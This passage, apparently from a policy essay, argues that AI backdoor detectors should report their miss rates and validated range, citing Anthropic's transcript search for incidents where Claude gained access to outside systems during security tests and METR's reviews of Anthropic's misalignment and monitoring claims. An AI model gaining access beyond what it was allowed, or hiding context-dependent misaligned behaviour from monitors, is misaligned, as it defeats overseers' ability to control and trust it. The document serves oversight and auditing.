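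$$\frac{\pi_1\beta+\pi_2(1-\alpha)}{\pi_1\beta+(1-\pi_1)(1-\alpha)}=\frac{0.0006+0.0099}{0.0006+0.9801}\approx 1.1\%$$

The scan has cut the total risk from 2% to 1.1%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the untested kinds. The customer would gain little from a more sensitive scanner of the same type and should look for a tool or other safeguard that covers those kinds.

A search can also fail because it doesn't cover the relevant material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. An AI agent helping with that search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident.

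Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Publishing these numbers was good practice, because outsiders can see what the company searched each time. Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but it leaves an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate, and Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the wider scan.

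### Objections to the two reports

Security teams may object that a list of known failures tells attackers what to build. Keeping the list secret does little to protect a detector that attackers can download, but a company that runs a private scanning service has a better reason to do so. It could publish its error rates and the broad kinds of backdoor it tested, and show the full detection curve only to an auditor. Customers could then ask the auditor whether a particular model is inside the validated range.

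METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked with Anthropic on similar terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions themselves, but they know how much of the important evidence was withheld.

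METR found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Letting a developer block publication altogether would be worse than allowing redactions, because favourable audits would be published and readers might never hear of the others. Auditors of backdoor detectors should refuse such a condition, or at least disclose it.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. Someone has to train the reference models, and a thorough coverage grid needs hundreds of them. But a small test is enough for the two reports if they state its size honestly. A developer who has tested only six models can still publish the result with its wide interval. TrojAI has already released more than 19,000 models that others can use. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated AI "red team" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body to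 test models before critical use. A certification body could also build one secret set of reference models and run many detectors on it, which would spread the cost.

This doesn't help much with the largest models. TrojAI only went up to 9 billion parameters, and few organisations could afford to plant backdoors in dozens of copies of a model many times that size. Until someone does, a report on such a model has to place it outside the validated range. Customers won't like that, but the limit applies even if the report omits it.

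Precise figures can also create false confidence. A reader who sees "2 of 100 such backdoors" may remember 2% and forget that it applies only to such backdoors. The interval accounts only for chance in the sample of reference models, not for differences between planted backdoors and real ones, which nobody has been able to measure. Developers can reduce the danger by giving counts instead of decimals and by putting the known failures beside the error rates. They should never print a probability that the model is clean, because that depends on what share of models are backdoored, which nobody knows. But leaving the figures out doesn't make readers more cautious. Customers told of a "low false-positive rate" will also form an impression of the tool, and they have no way to check it. Microsoft advises customers to treat its scanner as one of several defences, which is sensible advice for any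 such tool.

Finally, Lantern's figures describe version 3.2 and the attacks known when its developers tested it, so the validation report should give a date and list the events that would make it outdated, such as a change to the default settings or a published attack that evades the tool. Developers could also rerun the tool on a few weak reference models with every update, as laboratories do with weak samples.

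METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful precedent for detectors' reports. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 report, METR (2026) updated its own review, kept the original available and listed the differences in an appendix. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, applies its main conclusion specifically to the models of 15 July.

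### Who asks for such statements now

Official standards already call for parts of these reports, but none of the main ones requires a backdoor detector's false-negative rate.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, record which risks they will not or cannot measure, and evaluate whether their testing methods are effective. An organisation that followed all these recommendations for a backdoor scan would produce something like the two reports. But the framework is voluntary and sets no minimum performance. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes backdoors in detail but does not require reporting either.

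ISO, the international standards organisation, has two relevant documents. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how they manage AI. To be certified, they must either document measures for verifying and validating their AI systems, with criteria for using those measures, or justify leaving this control out. The standard lets them choose the measures, so a company could be certified without ever scanning for backdoors.

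ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the general standard for testing laboratories, is less well known in AI but more useful here. A laboratory must validate any method it developed itself or uses outside the method's intended scope. Its reports must identify the item and the method, disclose any departures from the method, and state that the results relate only to the items tested. If the laboratory declares that an item passes, it must document the rule behind that decision, taking into account the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting it. An accredited laboratory that scanned models under this standard would already have to write most of the specimen report.

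Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly names poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have "where appropriate" measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. The Act doesn't require the provider to state how often its poisoning checks fail, although a regulator could reasonably read Article 13 as a reason to ask. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require providers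 to carry out and document adversarial testing, but don't prescribe a test for backdoors.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House published deadlines in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

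| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own, sign up an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those safeguards, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

None of these commitments mentions backdoors or error rates. Stan also points out that the auditors have no set date to finish, so a company can meet its December deadline just by signing a contract. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

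Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. Medical laboratories must regularly pass blind tests on samples from an outside body, but nothing in the published deadlines would require an AI auditor to show that it can find a planted backdoor.

### Judging the method as well as the result

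An auditor can agree with a company's conclusion and still find that its methods don't support it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to believe Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

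A backdoor detector's false-negative rate measures how often it misses a backdoor that is present. If a method would give the result "low risk" whether the risk was low or high, that result is not evidence of low risk. Readers then have to rely on something else, as the reviewers did when they relied on the models' limited capabilities. Once models become more capable, the main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will be gone, but the weaknesses in its methods will remain.

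In its review of Anthropic's automated-research section, METR similarly assessed the conclusion separately from the threshold. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Jurkovic and colleagues also disclose the limits of their review. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

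Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind that most resembles a backdoor. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An auditor could test this by planting such behaviour in copies of a model, mixing them with clean copies and counting how many of the altered copies the company's assessment catches. The audit by Treutlein and colleagues was a small version of this test. Auditors hired under the White House accord could ask for a larger one that includes models trained to conceal their behaviour.
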